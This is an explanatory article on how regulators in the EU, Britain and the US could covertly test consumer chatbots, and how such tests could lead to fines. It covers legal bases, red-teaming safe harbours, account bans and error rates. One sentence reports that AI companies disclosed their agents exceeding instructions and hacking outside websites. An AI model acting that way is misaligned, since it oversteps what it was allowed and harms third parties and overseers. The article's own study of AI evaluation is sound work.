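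An authority that tests an AI service under the AI Act may use what it collects only for the purposes of that Act. If its testers noticed that a chatbot was giving bad loan advice, they apparently could not hand the conversations to a consumer authority as evidence, and the consumer authority would have to run the test itself.

Counts of the national authorities differ widely. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* counts existing product regulators, including a Greek recycling agency. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found in March that the Commission's list named a contact point for only eight of the 27 member states. In one version of that list, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, three of the eight were still awaiting a final national decision.

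The list also missed some appointments. By 17 June 2026, nine states had appointed both types of authority that the Act requires, according to the Future of Life Institute. Another 12, including France and Germany, had done so partly or had only proposals, and six had appointed neither. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's own evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. That is enough to run automated tests of a few leading assistants, but hardly enough to hold and grade long conversations with all of them.

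### A legal basis for an AI sweep

Article 74(11) of the AI Act lets national authorities and the Commission propose joint investigations, which the AI Office would help coordinate. It is the Act's nearest equivalent to a sweep, but it covers only categories of high-risk AI that "present a serious risk" in two or more member states. Most consumer assistants are not high-risk, so it would not cover them. Authorities would also need evidence of a serious risk before they started, although they usually run sweeps to find out whether a problem exists.

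It is unclear whether anyone has used the provision. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a meeting on 18 November at which member states compared their experience of market surveillance, and it mentions no joint investigation. This is only weak evidence that none has begun, but a joint investigation would have little to enforce while the main high-risk rules are postponed.

Consumer law offers a better basis. Article 29 of the European Union's 2017 regulation lets consumer authorities run sweeps and use their Article 9 powers during them, which include making test purchases under a false name. Authorities in 20 countries could therefore ask shops' chatbots the same refund questions without waiting for the AI Act, if enough of them chose to take part.

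### Britain: the chatbot as an employee

British enforcers can make test purchases under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. Under the CMA's March 2026 guidance, a business is responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and the business may also have to compensate customers.

The guidance is less helpful when a general assistant misstates a shop's refund rule. The shop did not choose or instruct the assistant, and the assistant's provider is not selling the headphones, so the comparison with a shop's employee no longer works. The provider still has duties towards its own users.

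### The United States

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. Its spokesperson gave no details, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The companies had recently disclosed cases in which their agents exceeded instructions and hacked outside websites. The FTC has not said whether it is also posing as a customer to test chatbots, though it has extensive experience with undercover shoppers.

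Federal law forbids "unfair or deceptive" practices, but the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first offence unless it broke a specific rule or an earlier order. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws, many of which allow penalties for a first offence. In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general wrote to the leading AI companies about sycophantic and delusional chatbot replies. They asked the companies to let independent evaluators test models before release, without retaliation, and publish the results without the companies' approval.

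Private testers can sometimes sue in their own right. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the company had told a Black tester that no apartments were available and a white tester that some were. The Supreme Court ruled that the Black tester could sue, even though she had never intended to rent, because the Fair Housing Act gives every person a right to truthful information about available housing. The white tester had no such claim because the company had told him the truth.

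A tester who asked a landlord's chatbot the same question would have a similar case. The tester should probably be a real person, because it is hard to see who is injured when software invents both the name and the message. The ruling helps testers less outside housing. Many consumer laws require the person suing to have lost money, and in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the Supreme Court required a concrete harm even where Congress had created a right to sue. In 2023 the Court dismissed a case about testers who check whether hotels meet disability law, without deciding whether they may sue. A tester who asks a shop's chatbot about a refund she doesn't want may therefore have good evidence but no right to sue, though she can still give the evidence to an authority or to a customer who did lose money.

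### Terms of service and banned accounts

Companies' terms often forbid what a covert tester has to do. In 2025, OpenAI's terms barred users from extracting answers automatically, and Anthropic's consumer terms barred access by bots or scripts without permission. Adults who register as children to test companion chatbots give a false age, which many services also forbid.

Breaking such terms is not necessarily a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to look for discrimination, and a US federal court held that doing so in breach of the sites' terms would not violate the main computer crime law. A company can still sue for breach of contract or close the account. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political adverts. A small research group may worry more about losing its accounts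 halfway through a test than about a lawsuit.

The companies have reasonable grounds for some of these rules. Someone who sends 3,000 messages about suicide methods from 50 new accounts may be a researcher or an attacker looking for a way past the safeguards. Competitors also use automated accounts to collect a model's answers and train their own models on them. If a company exempted anyone who claimed to be doing research, attackers and competitors would soon make that claim too.

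In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two commitments. The first is not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. The second is to protect those researchers' accounts, for instance by letting universities vet applicants or by offering an independent appeal against bans.

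Vetting in advance works well for someone looking for security holes, who usually doesn't mind if the company knows. It could ruin a mystery shopping test, because the company would know which accounts to treat carefully. To avoid this, an independent body could hold the list of test accounts and reveal an account only after the company had banned it. The company could then restore that account, though the researcher would have to leave it out of any later covert test.

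### From a bad answer to a penalty

An authority can act on weak evidence if it only wants to ask questions, but needs much more to fine a company.

| Response | What the authority needs | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for records | Reasonable grounds for asking | The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents |
| Public warning | Repeated failures in ordinary use, serious enough to tell people about | The Dutch warning about chatbots' voting advice |
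| Negotiated change | A fault the company agrees to fix, and a way to recheck it | The permanent disclaimers on three companies' chatbots in Italy |
| Penalty | Proof of a breach, after the company has had a chance to reply | The £12.4 million fine on Santander |

Only the Dutch warning and the Santander fine used evidence from covert testing, and the fine was also based on other evidence. The Commission's questions followed incidents that had already become public. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the incidents as the first test of the Act's enforcement. Uuk reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since.

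After most covert tests, the natural next step is to demand records. Suppose testers find that a shop's chatbot gives the wrong refund deadline in 2% of conversations. They know the failure rate but not how many customers were affected. If the shop's records show 500,000 refund questions a year, roughly 10,000 customers a year were affected, assuming the testers' questions resembled the customers'. The records may also show that staff knew about the fault for months.

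EU product authorities must state the "exact grounds" for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before they impose it. The company could use that time to fix only the answers it has been shown, so the authority should finish testing before it contacts the company and should keep some of its test questions undisclosed.

### Misleading two customers in a hundred

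A law against misleading customers seems to be written as if a seller either misleads them or doesn't. If a web page shows a false sale price, every visitor sees it, but a chatbot may give 98 customers the right deadline and two the wrong one. Its owner can then argue that a service with 98% accuracy does not mislead people.

In the EU, that argument is weak. In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which UPC, a Hungarian cable company, had given one customer the wrong end date for his subscription, which cost him about €18. The court held that giving incorrect information to a single consumer can be a misleading commercial practice, even if the mistake was unintentional and happened only once. The frequency, intent and harm can affect the penalty. On this reading, a chatbot that gives wrong answers to 2% of its 500,000 customers misleads 10,000 people, and its low error rate is a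 reason to reduce the fine.

A Canadian tribunal took a similar view of one customer's claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and that the correct rule was elsewhere on the website. The tribunal rejected both arguments and, without needing to know how many other passengers had received the right answer, awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

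Under American law, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. In a 1973 case about Firestone's tyre adverts, a federal appeals court thought that misleading 10% or 15% of buyers would be enough. Those percentages referred to how many people would misunderstand an advert that everyone saw, so they don't permit a chatbot to be wrong 9% of the time. When a chatbot invents a refund deadline, nearly everyone who receives that answer will be misled. It is still uncertain how an American court would treat a fault that appears at random.

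An authority's work is easier when a company advertises a figure for its product's accuracy. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. In a test on general-purpose content, the tool had been 53% accurate. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals AI summaries of patients' records and had advertised a "severe hallucination" rate below one in 100,000. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to disclose more about its products' accuracy.

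A claim like the one Pieces made takes far more testing to confirm than to refute. By the rule of three, a tester would have to read about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to support it with 95% confidence. But if the claim were true, someone who read 1,000 summaries would have only a 1% chance of finding any such errors, so finding two or three would be strong evidence against it.

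Many companies make no such claim, so an authority has to decide how much failure to tolerate. The CMA emphasises what a business does after it learns of a problem, and warns that a business may break the law if it doesn't act quickly. A test result therefore carries more weight once the authority has sent it to the business. Giving customers the wrong refund deadline in March may be an honest mistake, but repeating it in June is much harder to excuse if the CMA wrote to the business about it in April.

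The EU AI Act's new ban on sexual images is one of the few rules that allow for occasional failure. If an AI system wasn't intended to make such images, its provider breaks the ban only if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The amendments' explanatory text treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood, but it gives no percentage.

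One bad image would therefore prove little, so a tester would have to repeat ordinary requests many times, using photographs of adults who had agreed to take part, and run the same requests on rival services. If one app produced a banned image in 200 of 1,000 attempts and each rival did so in five or fewer, the app's provider could hardly claim that its safeguards were state of the art. If every app produced 200, the comparison would not help, and the authority would have to argue that better safeguards were possible. Nobody should test for child abuse material this way without clear legal authority, because making it is a crime in many countries.
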